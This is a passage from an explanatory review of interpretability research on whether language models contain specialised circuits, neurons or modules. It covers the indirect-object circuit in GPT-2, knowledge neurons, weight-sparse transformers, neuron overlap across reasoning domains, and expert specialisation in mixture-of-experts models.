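5. Name-mover heads, also at "to", attend to the names in the sentence. With "John" suppressed, most of their attention goes to "Mary", and they copy it to the output.
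6. Negative name-mover heads do the opposite and make "Mary" less probable. Wang and colleagues speculate that this hedging prevents very costly mistakes.
7. Backup name-mover heads do little of this copying in normal operation but take it over when the regular name movers are missing.

The signal in steps 2 to 4 is mainly the position of the first "John". The S-inhibition heads transmit this position and, to a lesser extent, the name itself. The induction heads therefore do a different job here from the copying that defines them.

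Wang and colleagues used the circuit to predict a mistake the model would make. If the circuit works by detecting repetition, a second mention of Mary should lead to the wrong answer. They inserted sentences like "Mary had a good day" before the last clause, and the model gave the wrong name the higher probability 23 percent of the time, up from 0.7 percent. An extra mention of John in the same place did not have this effect. This is good evidence that the model relies on repetition, although, as they acknowledge, someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing about the circuit.

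### Scoring the circuit

A circuit is faithful if it does the task about as well as the whole model. To test this, Wang and colleagues froze every head outside the circuit at its average activity over sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names. The average score difference was 3.56 for the whole model and 0.46 lower when only the circuit operated normally, so the circuit accounted for 87 percent of the model's preference.

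This percentage covers only part of what the model does in the task. Freezing a head at its average removes information about which name occurs where, but keeps whatever is the same in all the sentences, such as the fact that a name should come next. The circuit therefore explains how the model chooses between two names, but not why it produces a name at all. The experiment also left all the MLPs running. GPT-2 small could usually still do the task when any one MLP after the first was removed, but it failed when all of them were removed.

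A faithful circuit can also omit parts that the model uses. Wang and colleagues were surprised to find that removing all the name-mover heads lowered the score difference by only 5 percent, because the backup heads compensated. So a part may contribute to the intact model's output even if ablating it has little effect.

They therefore added a test of completeness. For any set K of the circuit's heads, removing K from the circuit should do about as much damage as removing K from the whole model. The circuit passed for random sets and for whole types of head. But when they searched for the most damaging sets, they found some for which the circuit and the model differed by 3.09, almost as much as the original preference. This means the model has components outside the 26 heads that can help with this task. A simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads was about as faithful as the full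 one, so testing faithfulness alone could not have shown what was missing.

### Knowledge neurons

Other researchers looked for where a model stores facts, rather than how its attention heads move information. In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) searched the MLP neurons of BERT, which was pretrained to fill in blanks in sentences instead of predicting the next token. They gave it several phrasings of the same fact, such as "The capital of Ireland is" followed by a blank.

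For each neuron, they raised its activity in small steps from zero to its normal level and added up the resulting changes in the probability of "Dublin". In principle, the total is the probability lost by switching off that neuron alone. They selected neurons whose total was at least a fifth of the highest, then kept only those selected for most phrasings of the fact.

This left an average of 4.13 neurons per fact, out of about 37,000. The number is small partly because the experimenters adjusted the required share of phrasings until the average fell between two and five. The overlap between facts is more informative. Two facts of the same kind, such as two capitals, shared 1.23 of these neurons on average, while facts of different kinds shared only 0.09. Setting a fact's neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29 percent on average, and doubling their activity raised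 it by 31 percent. Doing the same to neurons chosen only for being active had almost no effect on that probability.

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, applied the same search to grammar. BERT's choice between singular "this" or "that" and plural "these" or "those" depended on two neurons, one for each form. Suppressing the plural neuron made words like "these" and "several" less probable. It also affected "scattered", which can describe a singular noun, as in "scattered rioting", but occurs more often with plural ones. The neuron seems to reflect which words tend to occur together more than the grammatical rule.

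The effects were also too weak to support the idea that the neurons store the answer. Suppressing them reversed at most 5.2 percent of BERT's choices on the grammar tests. Even after a 29 percent drop in probability, "Dublin" would only fall from 0.6 to about 0.43 and may well remain the top answer. Niu and colleagues conclude that information is concentrated in these neurons, but the rest of the model still determines the final output.

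A stronger editing method, ROME, changes the MLP weights themselves and nearly always produces the intended answer on the edited prompt. Niu and colleagues used it on GPT-2 XL, another pretrained model, to replace "dentist" with "lawyer" as the person to see about a toothache. The model still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain". When they edited the model to use "is" instead of "are" after "the authors", it still used a plural verb after "the pilots".

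An edit can fail to spread because it was done badly, so these failures don't settle how the model stores facts. They do undermine the idea that a small set of neurons holds a fact for use by the rest of the model. The case for specialisation largely survives this criticism, because a neuron that affects plural words much more than other words is still specialised in a sense, but for a pattern of wording.

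### When circuits appear, and whether they last

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, studied a family of pretrained models called Pythia. Pythia's developers saved 154 copies of each model during training on 300 billion tokens. The tasks included identifying indirect objects, choosing a plausible later year, and matching a verb to its subject in phrases like "The keys on the cabinet". For each copy of the models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, the researchers searched for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80 percent of the model's performance and contained at most 5 percent of the connections between components.

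Induction heads appeared in most models soon after 2 billion tokens, much as Olsson and colleagues had found. Name-mover heads appeared between 2 and 8 billion tokens, during or just before the point at which the models learned the indirect-object task. These heads did not appear much sooner in larger models than in smaller ones. The timing may depend on the length of the training texts. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) derived in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* that, for a simplified transformer, the time until an induction head emerges grows with the square of the text length.

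Individual heads sometimes changed function during training, while performance stayed steady. In the Pythia model with 160 million parameters, one head began acting as a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at 30 billion. Another head stopped helping to continue sequences (from "Thursday" to "Friday", for instance) late in training, just as a third head became better at it.

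The method of solving the indirect-object task hardly changed after the circuit formed. From then until the end of training, name movers and similar heads accounted for more than 70 percent of the direct effect on the answer, and the other steps were also stable. Models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters used the same method, with small differences. For example, the smallest had no duplicate-token heads. Larger models used more components for the same task.

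A specialised function can evidently persist while the heads that perform it change. In that respect it is unlike a brain region or a hardwired module in Fodor's sense. A list of heads therefore describes only one model at one point in training. The evidence comes from a single family of models and simple tasks that fairly small models can learn. Tigges and colleagues warn that harder tasks allow more kinds of solution, so different models might solve them differently.

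### Attribution graphs

By 2025, many researchers had moved from studying heads and neurons to studying features. In one approach, they train a substitute for the model's MLP layers, called a transcoder. Only a few of its units are active at a time, and most respond to something recognisable. An attribution graph shows how much each active unit contributes to later units and to the output for a single prompt. Lindsey and colleagues used such graphs in 2025 to study a Claude model. Because that model was post-trained, the circuits they found may not exist in the same form in its base model.

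The graph describes the substitute, which computes differently from the original and only approximates its results. In a related case that Bushnaq and colleagues cite, researchers replaced the activity of one layer of GPT-4 with a combination of features from a dictionary of 16 million. The altered model predicted text about as well as GPT-4 would have after 10 percent of its pretraining computation. A clear graph can therefore still leave out much of the model's ability. It can reflect the choice of features as well as the mechanism, as Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) point out in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*.

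### Training a model to have small circuits

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI instead trained models whose circuits would be easy to find. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had only a few connections. The models learned to predict Python code and had no post-training.

The experimenters wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that reached an average loss of 0.15, or a probability of about 0.86 for the right answer. They held everything outside the circuit at its average activity. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. Removing a circuit while leaving the rest of the model intact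 severely impaired performance on the task.

The circuit for closing strings does the task almost perfectly with two MLP neurons and one attention head. One neuron is active at any opening quotation mark, and the other's activation is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. At the end of the string, the head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type.

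Another circuit determines whether to close one bracket or two at the end of a list. An attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text, and a second head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list. The average shrinks as the text gets longer, which correctly predicts that the model will fail on long lists. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake, which suggests that they use a similar method, even though it is much harder to isolate in them.

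*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines single weights. In sparse models, a substantial fraction of the remaining weights had an explanation that held up individually. This was not true of the ordinary models tested, including a small Pythia model.

These results show that a transformer can predict code, at least to some extent, with compact and specialised parts, but sparse training forces it to do so. With the same total number of weights, sparser models predicted worse, and Gao and colleagues could not keep the circuits readable beyond some tens of millions of nonzero weights. The 16-fold difference suggests that ordinary pretraining spreads even simple functions over many more neurons and connections. As with the rotated layer earlier, some of that spread may come from counting neurons when the real parts are directions.

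### Splitting the weights

Bushnaq and colleagues avoid both problems because their method works on an ordinary pretrained model and describes the model's own weights instead of a substitute. The method breaks the weights into matrices, each of which responds to one direction in the input activations and produces output along one direction.

Their small model had 9,972 pieces in use, and on average only 205, about 2 percent, mattered for the prediction at any one token. This is perhaps the most direct evidence that an ordinary language model uses different small parts for different inputs. But the training procedure rewarded selecting fewer pieces, so the figure means little unless the selected pieces reproduce the model's behaviour.

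The important pieces alone only partly reproduce the original model's performance. The original model had a loss of 2.71 nats per token. With only the important pieces switched on, the loss was between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on how strictly the researchers defined "important". The original model had reached that level after 8 to 12 percent of its pretraining computation. When the researchers instead removed random amounts of the supposedly unimportant pieces, the loss was 2.84, which the original model had reached after 27 percent of its pretraining computation.

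These percentages look worse than the losses because late pretraining improves prediction only slightly. But a model also learns rarer and subtler things late in pretraining, and these may depend on many small contributions that the method classifies as unimportant. An intensive search for harmful combinations of the unimportant pieces eventually found some that made the model's predictions useless. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think a good decomposition has to survive every such attack, since enough small disturbances could break any network, but it is unclear how much it should survive.

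### From a circuit to a module

None of these results shows that a circuit is a module, meaning a part that can change with little effect on other tasks. Faithfulness tests whether a circuit is sufficient for its task when the rest of the model is frozen, and ablation tests whether it is necessary. Both usually measure performance only on prompts chosen for that task. An attention head could pass both tests for indirect objects and be just as important for recipes or legal contracts. Testing whether a circuit is separable requires ablating it and measuring the damage on those other kinds of text.

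Even in a model built to be simple, the two neurons and the parts of the attention head in the string-closing circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and closing strings uses only 9 of them. Gao and colleagues also found that some of these components respond to exactly the same thing across all the training data, but others do not.

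## Do whole abilities occupy separate sets of neurons?

People who describe a pretrained model as a collection of modules usually mean modules for broad abilities, such as grammar, arithmetic or understanding other people's feelings, rather than for something as narrow as closing quotation marks. To find out whether broad abilities have their own neurons, researchers score the MLP neurons on many tasks and check whether the same neurons score highest on different tasks.

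### Scoring and grouping neurons

Zhang and colleagues did this for two pretrained models, T5 and Switch Transformer, both trained to fill in missing stretches of text. Of the 576 yes-or-no tests they used, 529 concerned word meaning, such as whether a sentence uses "bank" in the financial sense. Another 39 concerned facts, such as whether a statement names the right capital. The remaining 8 came from standard language-processing tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive.

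For each test, the researchers recorded each neuron's highest activation in each text and measured how well this number alone separated the "yes" texts from the "no" texts. A high score means that an observer could infer the answer from the neuron's activation, but the model itself may not use the neuron that way, as the motion and colour networks showed.

Zhang and colleagues then took the best-scoring 1 percent of neurons in each layer for each test. Two unrelated lists would overlap by about 1 percent by chance, and the lists from models with random weights overlapped by about that much. After pretraining, the lists for two tests of the same kind overlapped significantly more than the lists for tests of different kinds. The separation was only partial, because the lists for facts and the lists for tasks also overlapped with each other well above chance.

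Neurons that specialise in one function could still be scattered across a layer. T5 has no built-in groups of neurons, so the researchers divided each layer into 16 groups using correlations between neurons, without changing the model. They called a group functional if it contained more of the top neurons for one kind of test than expected by chance.

By this standard, 34 percent of the groups were functional for word meaning, 21 percent for facts and 12 percent for tasks. For random groups, the figures were 25, 6 and 1 percent. Random groups can meet the standard because the same neurons tend to score well on many tests of one kind. The grouping improved on chance by a good deal for facts and tasks, and by less for word meaning.

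Zhang and colleagues tested whether the groups matter to the model's behaviour by adding random noise to the groups in T5 that scored best on four of the language-processing tasks. Disturbing a tenth of the groups in the last four layers, or about 3 percent of all groups, lowered average accuracy by nearly 30 percent, to about the level of guessing. Accuracy also fell on five datasets that the researchers had not used to choose the groups. Above a certain amount of noise, disturbing whole groups did more damage than disturbing the same number of individually high-scoring neurons, which suggests that the neurons in a group work together.

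This experiment is weaker evidence for specialisation than it looks. It measured the damage only on language-processing tasks, not on word senses or facts, so the disturbed groups might be important for everything. Showing that they are specialised would have required a double dissociation, in which disturbing one group impairs one ability but not another, and disturbing a second group does the reverse.

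In Switch Transformer, which has groups of neurons built in, restricting the model to some of the groups had slight effects. Zhang and colleagues restricted it to groups without the relevant function and then trained it further on the tasks. Its average score was 72.8, compared with 73.2 for the unrestricted model and 74.5 for a model restricted to the groups with that function. The further training may have allowed other neurons to take over the function.

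The groups formed early in training. Zhang and colleagues pretrained both models again from scratch and, at each saved stage, ranked the groups and the single neurons by their scores. The ranking of the groups had largely settled after about 15 percent of training (a correlation of 0.9 between one saved stage and the next), while the ranking of single neurons took about 75 percent of training to settle.

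An average over many neurons is bound to be steadier than a single neuron, but that doesn't fully explain why the groups settled sooner than individual neurons, because random groups of the same size settled more slowly than the real ones. The researchers infer that pretraining first forms a coarse modular structure and then refines the neurons within it. For T5, they took the groups from the finished model, so the early structure could be identified only after training.

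### Pruning one ability away

Pruning tests separability more directly than scores do. An experimenter compares how active each neuron is on two kinds of text, removes the neurons that favour one kind, and checks how well the model still predicts the other. In experiments on Meta's OPT and Galactica models, pruning worked moderately well at removing the ability to predict computer code while keeping the ability to predict other text, and it worked better in larger models. Separating Python from code in general was much harder. Attention heads also seemed less specialised than MLP neurons, which matters because most studies in this area look only at MLP neurons.

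Pochinkov and colleagues (2024), in *Modularity in Transformers*, combined selective pruning with the kind of grouping that Zhang and colleagues used, and applied both to an image model and the language model Mistral 7B. They found clusters of task-specific neurons, which overlapped to varying degrees between related tasks. The groups produced by the grouping method matched the task-specific neurons better in the early and late layers than in the middle ones.

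They also found that the same pattern of important neurons persisted to some extent in models with random weights. Random weights cannot encode any ability, so different kinds of input evidently drive different neurons to some degree even before training. Researchers who compare neuron lists need to subtract this effect before attributing the division to pretraining.

### Forty-six tasks in four domains

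Neuroscientists locate a function in the brain by comparing its activity in two conditions, such as reading sentences and reading lists of made-up words. AlKhamissi and colleagues applied this idea to language models in 2025. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) report in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* that AlKhamissi's team found language-selective neurons and showed that language tasks depended on them, but had mixed results when extending the approach to reasoning.

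Han and colleagues then carried out a much larger comparison. They used 46 tasks in four domains, each of which corresponds to a distinct network in the human brain:

- Language (8 tasks), such as choosing "stand" or "stands" to fit the subject.
- Formal reasoning (20 tasks), which covers arithmetic, logic, and computer code and simple algorithms.
- Physical reasoning (9 tasks), such as whether a rubber duck floats or sinks.
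- Social reasoning (9 tasks), such as how someone feels after losing a competition.

Each task consists of minimal pairs, in which a small change to the prompt changes the right answer. For example, "132 − 129 =" becomes "130 − 129 =", which changes the answer from 3 to 1. The researchers kept only pairs where the model answered both prompts correctly, and only tasks where it did so at least 60 percent of the time. Guessing would get both right 25 percent of the time.

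Patching every neuron separately, as in the search for the indirect-object circuit, would take far too long in models with millions of neurons. Han and colleagues estimated the result for all neurons at once:

attribution = (activation on the original prompt − activation on the alternative prompt) × gradient

The gradient is how much the right answer's score, relative to the wrong answer's, changes per unit of the neuron's activation. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 2.0 after "The keys on the table" and 0.5 after "The key on the table", and each extra unit of activation raises the score of "are" relative to "is" by 0.1. Its attribution is the difference in activation times the gradient, or 1.5 × 0.1 = 0.15. A neuron that responds strongly to plurals but has no influence on the verb gets an attribution of zero, and so does an influential neuron that doesn't distinguish "keys" from "key".

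Han and colleagues computed this at the last token before the answer, added up the results over all the pairs in a task, and kept the top 0.1 percent of neurons. They did this for six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters, so each list contained about 1,300 to 2,500 neurons.

### Overlap and damage

The researchers measured overlap by intersection over union (IoU), the fraction of neurons on either list that appear on both. It averaged 12.9 percent for two tasks in the same domain and 3.0 percent for tasks in different domains, and the difference appeared in all six models. When an algorithm sorted the tasks into four clusters by overlap alone, the clusters largely matched the four domains, scoring 0.78 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match.

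In the ablation test, they took the top neurons for one task and, while the model did another task, replaced each neuron's activity with the value it would have had on the alternative version of the prompt. For example, if the model is completing "The actresses" and some neurons are set to the values they would have after "The actress", the model may produce "stands". Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks came from the same domain and 2.5 points when they came from different domains.

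| Domain | Overlap within the domain | Overlap with other domains | Accuracy loss on the domain's other tasks | Accuracy loss on other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Physical reasoning | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

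Formal reasoning strongly affects the overall averages because pairs of its 20 tasks make up about two thirds of all same-domain pairs. If each domain counted equally, the average loss within a domain would be about 19 points instead of 25.9.

Language is the most clearly separate ability. Interfering with its neurons barely affected reasoning, and interfering with the reasoning neurons lowered accuracy on language by only 0.4 points. Social reasoning is the least clearly separate. Interfering with its own neurons lowered its accuracy by 7.9 points, and interfering with those of other domains lowered it by 3.7, a difference that was not statistically significant.

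To show what the damage looks like in ordinary output, Han and colleagues asked one of the models, Qwen2.5-32B, how a rubber band left in a hot car for days would differ from one kept at room temperature. When they switched off the language neurons, the answer had grammatical errors but its physics remained correct. Switching off the physical-reasoning neurons instead produced a grammatical answer with incorrect physics. They had to remove 5 percent of the neurons for this demonstration, instead of 0.1 percent, and a single question is only an illustration.

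The size of the losses also depends on how the neurons are altered. Giving a neuron its value from the alternative prompt feeds the model misleading information, which is worse than giving it none. In Qwen2.5-32B, this lowered accuracy within formal reasoning by 32.9 points, while setting the same neurons to their average activity lowered it by 8.0 and setting them to zero by 6.2. Within physical reasoning, the corresponding losses were 14.9, 1.8 and 3.7 points.

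Under all three methods, losing a domain's neurons still reduced accuracy more in that domain than in others, so by this test the neurons are specialised. But the model kept most of each ability without its supposedly critical neurons, even though those neurons normally carry much of the information that decides the answer.

### What an overlap of 12.9 percent means

An IoU of 12.9 percent seems low for tasks that supposedly share a module. If each task's list contains the top 2,000 of a model's 2 million neurons, two lists with that IoU have about 457 neurons in common, or 23 percent of each list. So if arithmetic and code belong to one formal-reasoning module, it is a loose one, because tasks within the same domain depend mostly on different top neurons.

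Tasks in different domains also share far more neurons than expected by chance. An IoU of 3.0 percent means about 117 shared neurons, while chance would give two. Even if all the top neurons came from the same quarter of the network, chance would give only eight.

Longer lists of neurons overlap more across domains. When Han and colleagues repeated the analysis with the top 5 percent of neurons, the overlap was 14.1 percent within domains and 10.2 percent across them, compared with about 2.6 percent expected by chance. In Qwen2.5-32B, interfering with the top 5 percent lowered accuracy by 43.0 points within a domain and 16.6 points in other domains.

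So the sharp division holds for a small group of highly influential neurons. Many other neurons each contribute a little and serve several domains. Similarly, Bushnaq and colleagues found that the few most important pieces reproduced only part of the model's performance.

Separate neurons can also carry the same content. Two neurons in different layers can add the same vector to the residual stream, and later parts of the model then receive the same input whichever of the two was active. A model can also hold two copies of one function in different places, like the networks with two adders. But superposition tends to hide specialisation in individual neurons, so finding this much specialisation in neurons is more impressive than finding it in specially chosen directions.

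### Neurons that minimal pairs cannot reveal

A neuron that is equally active on both versions of a prompt has an attribution of zero, however much the model depends on it. For example, a neuron that responds to subtraction, or indicates that the answer should be a number, would be equally active on "132 − 129 =" and "130 − 129 =", so it would be left off the list. Ablation that replaces a neuron's activity with its value from the alternative prompt would also miss it, because the two values are the same.

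Setting neurons to zero or to their average value could reveal such neurons, but Han and colleagues applied these methods only to neurons they had already selected using minimal pairs. Wang and colleagues' study of the indirect-object circuit had a similar gap.

Because of this blind spot, the method probably misses some of the machinery that all domains share. Many of the prompts include an instruction, such as to reply with only the chosen statement, and the neurons that make the model comply should behave the same way in both versions. The method also misses neurons that serve a whole domain, like the one for subtraction, so it is hard to say whether the true contrast between domains is larger or smaller than the measured one. The finding of largely distinct neurons applies to those that decide between two answers and doesn't cover all the processing that leads up to that choice.

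Some of the tasks make this problem worse. In three of the four logic tasks, the premises stay the same and only the question changes, from "Which is right?" to "Which is wrong?" A typical item states that U or W is true and that U is false. A neuron that represents the conclusion, W, could be equally active in both versions, and the method would then miss its role in the inference. It would instead pick out neurons that combine the conclusion with the word "right" or "wrong". Two of the physical tasks also change only the question, for instance from asking which object is easier to stack to asking which is harder.

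The analysis also leaves out attention heads and the activity of MLP neurons at earlier tokens, where the model processes most of the problem. If attention is less specialised than the MLPs, as the pruning experiments suggest, including the heads would make the domains look less separate.

### Is it only similar wording?

Prompts in the same domain resemble each other. Seven of the nine physical tasks use the same template, with two solved examples before the question. Tasks in a domain could therefore share neurons that respond to the prompts' similar wording rather than neurons that take part in the reasoning.

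Han and colleagues also tried to group the 46 tasks by the similarity of their prompts alone. The best of four similarity measures produced groups that matched the domains with a score of 0.39, compared with 0.78 for groups based on neurons. They then estimated how much sharing a domain adds to the overlap between two tasks' neurons after accounting for prompt similarity. The coefficient was between 0.38 and 0.47 with three cruder measures of similarity, but 0.14 with a measure designed to match human judgements of sentence meaning, which was still statistically significant. Much of the apparent effect of domain is therefore associated with similarity of subject matter, but some remains after accounting for it.

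As another check, Han and colleagues ran the same analysis on GPT-2 small. It got both versions right on 77 percent of the language pairs, but on only 3 percent of the formal, 5 percent of the physical and 9 percent of the social pairs. The three reasoning rates are below the 25 percent expected from guessing because GPT-2 usually preferred the same answer for both versions. In GPT-2's neurons, language separated from the three kinds of reasoning, but these did not clearly separate from one another. Han and colleagues conclude that the modular structure depends on a model's ability to do the tasks and isn't built into the data.

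That partly answers the worry about the data. If the prompts alone produced the pattern, a model that can read but not reason should show it too. But the contrast is smaller than it may seem, because GPT-2's overlap was still 2.7 times as high within domains as across them, compared with 3.5 times in the two large models with the lowest ratios.

The method can also find little when a model ignores the difference between two prompts. GPT-2 might contain a separate group of neurons for physical reasoning that is too weak to change its answers. The comparison therefore can't establish that separate reasoning neurons appear only once a model can reason.

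### A less tidy division

The result also depends on how researchers sort tasks into abilities. *Are Formal and Functional Linguistic Mechanisms Dissociated in Language Models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2026) divides them into formal linguistic tasks, such as producing grammatical text, and functional ones, such as reasoning and retrieving facts. Models are much better at the formal tasks, and there is a precedent in neuroscience for separate mechanisms. Han and colleagues summarise the outcome as "some degree of separation", which is considerably weaker than their own conclusion.

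They object that "functional" lumps together abilities that use different brain networks. The objection is reasonable, because in their own results arithmetic and physical reasoning share few top neurons, and a category containing both could hardly look like one module. But the same doubt applies to their own categories. Five of their eight language tasks test grammatical agreement, such as matching a verb to its subject or "these" to a plural noun. Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2026), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, report that various kinds of agreement draw on shared units. The neat language domain may therefore be mostly an agreement domain, with other parts of language, such as following a long argument or choosing a tone, left untested.

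The match with the human brain calls for similar caution, because Han and colleagues assigned many of their 46 tasks to brain networks from general knowledge of each network. They acknowledge that nobody has directly tested those tasks against brain activity.

They suggest that a model's abilities separate because they would otherwise interfere with each other. A brain has another reason to specialise, since it saves energy when few of its neurons are active, but nothing in a language model's training penalises active neurons. Predicting the end of a detective novel may require deduction, a guess at the characters' motives and a sense of whether the bullet could have come through the window. If the same neurons handled all of these, their signals could interfere, and improving one ability could damage another. On this account, the neurons are separate because the model uses several abilities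 together, which counts against describing those abilities as isolated modules.

### Do the findings apply to pretrained models?

All six large models that Han and colleagues studied had been through post-training. The only model in their study without post-training was GPT-2 small, and it did not show the separation between kinds of reasoning. But it is about 200 times smaller than the smallest of the six, so this result is weak evidence about what pretraining can produce in a large model.

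Han and colleagues chose post-trained models because these do the tasks more reliably. They argue that circuits are largely the same before and after post-training, citing Hanna and colleagues and two studies from 2024. Prakash and colleagues concluded from a case study of entity tracking (keeping track of which object is where in a text) that further training enhances existing mechanisms. Kissane and colleagues reported that sparse autoencoders, which are learned dictionaries of the features in a model's activity, usually transfer between a base model and its chat version.

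These findings make it likely that much of what Han and colleagues found was already there after pretraining. It would be surprising if a comparatively short period of post-training had built separate neurons for arithmetic and for emotions. But entity tracking is only one ability, and a dictionary can transfer between two models that represent the same features, even if they rely on those features to different degrees in different tasks. Such differences matter because the overlap figures depend on how neurons rank by importance. If further training enhances existing mechanisms, it could also push certain neurons into the top 0.1 percent and make a weak separation between abilities look strong.

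A direct test would not be difficult, because developers have released base versions of several of these models, including Qwen2.5-32B. Anyone could run the same 46 tasks on both versions of a model, with a few solved examples in each prompt to show the base model what to do. Until someone does, the best direct evidence about pretrained models comes from studies like that of Zhang and colleagues, which found specialised neurons but tested far less thoroughly how separable they are.

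## Are the experts in mixture-of-experts models specialists?

Researchers had to search for specialised parts in the networks discussed so far, but many current language models also have parts that engineers separated in advance. In these mixture-of-experts models, a layer has several alternative sets of MLP neurons, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token, so the model can have many parameters without using them all at every step. Engineers provide the experts, but training determines what each one does. An expert therefore need not specialise in a subject such as medicine or law, despite its name.

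### One token through eight experts

Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2024), in *Mixtral of Experts*, describe a model with 32 layers and eight experts in each. Every layer also has a router, a matrix W that turns the vector x at a token's position into eight scores. Suppose the token is "gate" in "The dogs near the gate". With invented numbers, a layer does the following:

1. The router computes the scores Wx = (0.2, 1.9, −0.5, 0.7, −1.2, 1.1, 0.0, 0.4).
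2. The layer keeps the k highest scores. In Mixtral k = 2, so it keeps those of expert 2 (1.9) and expert 6 (1.1).
3. It converts these two scores into weights that add up to 1. Expert 2 gets e^1.9 / (e^1.9 + e^1.1) = 0.69, and expert 6 gets 0.31.
4. Only these two experts run. The layer adds 0.69 × E₂(x) + 0.31 × E₆(x) to the residual stream, where E₂(x) and E₆(x) are the experts' outputs.

The next layer has its own router and eight experts. After the last layer, the token has passed through 64 of the model's 256 experts, so a single expert is a small part of one layer rather than a complete model.

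The experts replace only the MLP. The attention heads run for every token, whichever experts the router selects, and all the experts use the same residual stream. Some models also have a shared expert that processes every token. The experts have separate parameters, but the architecture makes them no more isolated than the other parts of a transformer.

### Subjects or surface patterns?

Jiang and colleagues looked for subject specialists in Mixtral and found no obvious ones. In the three layers they examined, the router distributed tokens over the experts in much the same way for scientific papers, biology abstracts and philosophy papers. The distribution was slightly different only for a collection of computer-generated maths problems. Routing depended more on the form of the text than on its subject. For example, the router always sent the tokens that indent code to the same experts.

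In *OLMoE*, Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues (2024) found more specialisation in a model with 64 experts per layer, eight of which process each token. One expert in the first layer processed nearly all the tokens from scientific papers, compared with the 12.5 percent it would process if the router spread them evenly. The router spread general web text much more evenly. In a middle layer, one expert favoured religious words such as "Jesus" and "Quran", and another favoured words for family members. These look like small subjects, although a router could recognise them from vocabulary alone.

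Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that Mixtral's experts are so alike because its developers started them all from one existing model without experts. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Demons in the Detail*, propose another cause. If a router favours a few experts early in training, those experts improve fastest and soon dominate the layer. Developers therefore usually add a penalty for uneven use:

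balancing loss = N × Σᵢ fᵢPᵢ

N is the number of experts, fᵢ the fraction of tokens that the router sends to expert i, and Pᵢ the average probability it gives that expert. With eight experts, the loss is 1 if the router uses them all equally and 4 if two experts share all the tokens equally.

Training software usually computes this loss over a handful of texts at a time. If they are all computer code, the loss pushes the router to spread code over all the experts, so none can specialise in it. Qiu and colleagues computed the loss over hundreds of texts from different sources. In their comparison, no expert trained with the usual method processed more than 15 percent of the code or maths tokens, while many trained with the new method processed more than 20 percent of the maths tokens. The model trained with the new method also predicted text better. The improvement was almost as large when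 they computed the loss on a small random sample of tokens from the mixed texts, so the variety of the text mattered more than the amount.

Early models therefore lacked subject specialists partly as a side effect of their training. That can't be the whole explanation, because OLMoE's developers also balanced over small batches and still got an expert for scientific papers. Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3 use looser balancing methods, as *Seeing but Not Thinking* (2026) explains, so findings about Mixtral may not apply to them. *Semantic Specialization in MoE Appears with Scale* (Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues, 2025) tested DeepSeek-R1, a much larger post-trained model, on words with several senses and concluded that its routing depends more on meaning than routing in earlier models does.

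### Specialised neurons in mixed experts

The router can only respond to what the rest of the model has put into the residual stream. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, start from a simple property of matrices:

‖Wx₁ − Wx₂‖ ≤ ‖W‖ × ‖x₁ − x₂‖

Here ‖W‖ is the largest factor by which the router's matrix can stretch a vector. If two tokens have nearly the same vector, they must get nearly the same scores. Texts on different subjects tend to have less similar vectors, which is enough to produce some division by subject. But the inequality only limits how much the scores can differ, so tokens with very different vectors can still go to the same experts. In the last layers of gpt-oss-20b, a post-trained model, the router chose nearly the same experts for an exam question and a passage about the history of Wimbledon while the model processed the prompt.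 The choice of experts diverged only as the model generated its answer to the question.

Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, argue that each expert specialises in many unrelated things. They studied gpt-oss-20b and OLMoE using sparse autoencoders (learned dictionaries of features). For each expert in a late layer, they found the 20 features that best predicted whether the router would select it, and sorted these features by meaning into about 50 groups. An expert's 20 features fell into an average of 11.3 groups in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE, compared with about 16.6 expected for 20 random features.

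An expert's features are thus somewhat more alike than expected by chance. Lasy and colleagues say that a subject specialist's features should all fall into one group, which seems too strict. With 50 groups, a good medical expert could have features in separate groups for anatomy, diseases and drugs. Still, 11 groups is a lot for one subject. Lasy and colleagues' explanation, also given for superposition in neurons, is that features that rarely occur together can share an expert.

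In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) measured how much each neuron inside the experts adds to the residual stream, taking the router's weights into account. They then selected the top 6.25 percent of neurons in each layer for several kinds of text, including maths, medicine, code and Chinese. Two samples of the same kind of text shared 58 to 74 percent of these neurons, depending on the model. Samples of different kinds shared 15 to 24 percent, compared with about 6 percent expected by chance.

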